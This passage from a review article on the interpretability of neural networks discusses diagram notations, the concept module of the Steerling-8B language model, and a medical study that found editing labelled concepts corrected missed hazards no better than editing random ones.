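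Unlike string diagrams, Barbiero's drawings specify the arithmetic as well as the connections, so a designer can show, for example, that each concept passes through its own small network before the results are added. Some common operations, such as activation functions and keeping only the largest values, need extra symbols. Barbiero acknowledges that full drawings of leading models soon become unwieldy and recommends using them alongside a less detailed type of diagram.

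The article reports no accuracy or cost because Barbiero diagrammed existing designs and didn't train a new one. The largest is Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model from Guide Labs. Simplified to a single attention head, its essential operations take 33 lines of code. Near the end, the model scores a large set of concepts for each token, keeps the strongest and subtracts their contribution from the token's list of numbers, leaving the residual. It then adds the contribution back and computes its output from the total.

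In this simplified version, the concept step splits the output into a part with concepts attached and a residual. Adding the two back together gives the same output unless someone edits the concepts first. For example, if one of the token's numbers is 5 and the concepts account for 3 of it, the residual is 2 and the total is 5. If the concepts accounted for 4, the residual would be 1 and the total would still be 5.

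Guide Labs' own report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), states that the concept module makes up 4% of Steerling-8B's parameters. The model's average benchmark score is within about 10% of those of open models of similar size, but those models used roughly 2 to 16 times as much computing power in training, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from the concepts. Guide Labs made a better comparison by training smaller models with and without a concept module, across a thousandfold range of computing power. The module slightly reduced performance, and the reduction didn't grow with scale.

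A concept module is useful only if the output depends on concepts that people can inspect. Steerling-8B has about 33,000 concepts with human labels and 101,000 without. *The Standard Interpretable Model* left the unlabelled ones out of the calculation and found that about 500 labelled concepts were enough to bring the violation score below 0.1. That is still too many for a person to take in, but keeping only the top 16 made the model worse at predicting text.

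### Whether people understand models better

None of the articles proposing these definitions tests whether using them helps people understand or predict models. Tull and colleagues work through examples, Barbiero and colleagues argue for a position, and Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues avoid human judgement so that a computer can optimise their measure.

*The Standard Interpretable Model* argues that once the premises about the user are fixed, whether a model satisfies the symmetries is a mathematical question that requires no user studies. Studies are needed only to choose the premises and to test claims such as "a human can correctly predict this model's behaviour on unseen inputs". The distinction is sound, but hospitals and courts care about that last claim, and a proof based on assumptions about users doesn't show that real users fit them.

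Madsen and colleagues ran a human study on whether people find Steerling-8B's library of concepts interpretable. The study is relevant to the labels, but people can agree on what a concept means and still fail to predict how the model will use it.

A medical test of Steerling-8B looked at whether labelled concepts help to correct mistakes. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, gave the model 400 descriptions and messages from patient care, 144 of which contained a hazard that called for action. It detected 51 of the 144. The researchers then changed the concepts most closely associated with each type of hazard and reran the cases that doctors had written:

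| Change to the concepts | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard concepts switched off | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Random concepts switched off | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |

The difference between the two rows was not statistically significant, so choosing concepts by their link to the hazard was no better than choosing at random. Of the five strengths Basu and colleagues tried, switching hazard concepts off worked best, which is odd because the labels suggest switching them on.

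The method of intervention may partly explain the poor result. Basu and colleagues overwrote the concept scores, whereas *The Standard Interpretable Model* describes steering Steerling by adding concepts to the network's early layers. In a small model of the same type, that method strongly changed how likely the model was to use related words. However, getting a model to use related words is easier than correcting a medical judgement.

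The definitions could be tested directly by giving two groups of people the same model, but only one of them a labelled diagram, and asking both to predict the model's outputs. The test would have to include cases the model gets wrong. Anyone who can tell a left-hand glove from a right-hand one can predict the outputs of an accurate glove classifier without a diagram, but only someone who knew about the dark backgrounds could predict its mistakes.
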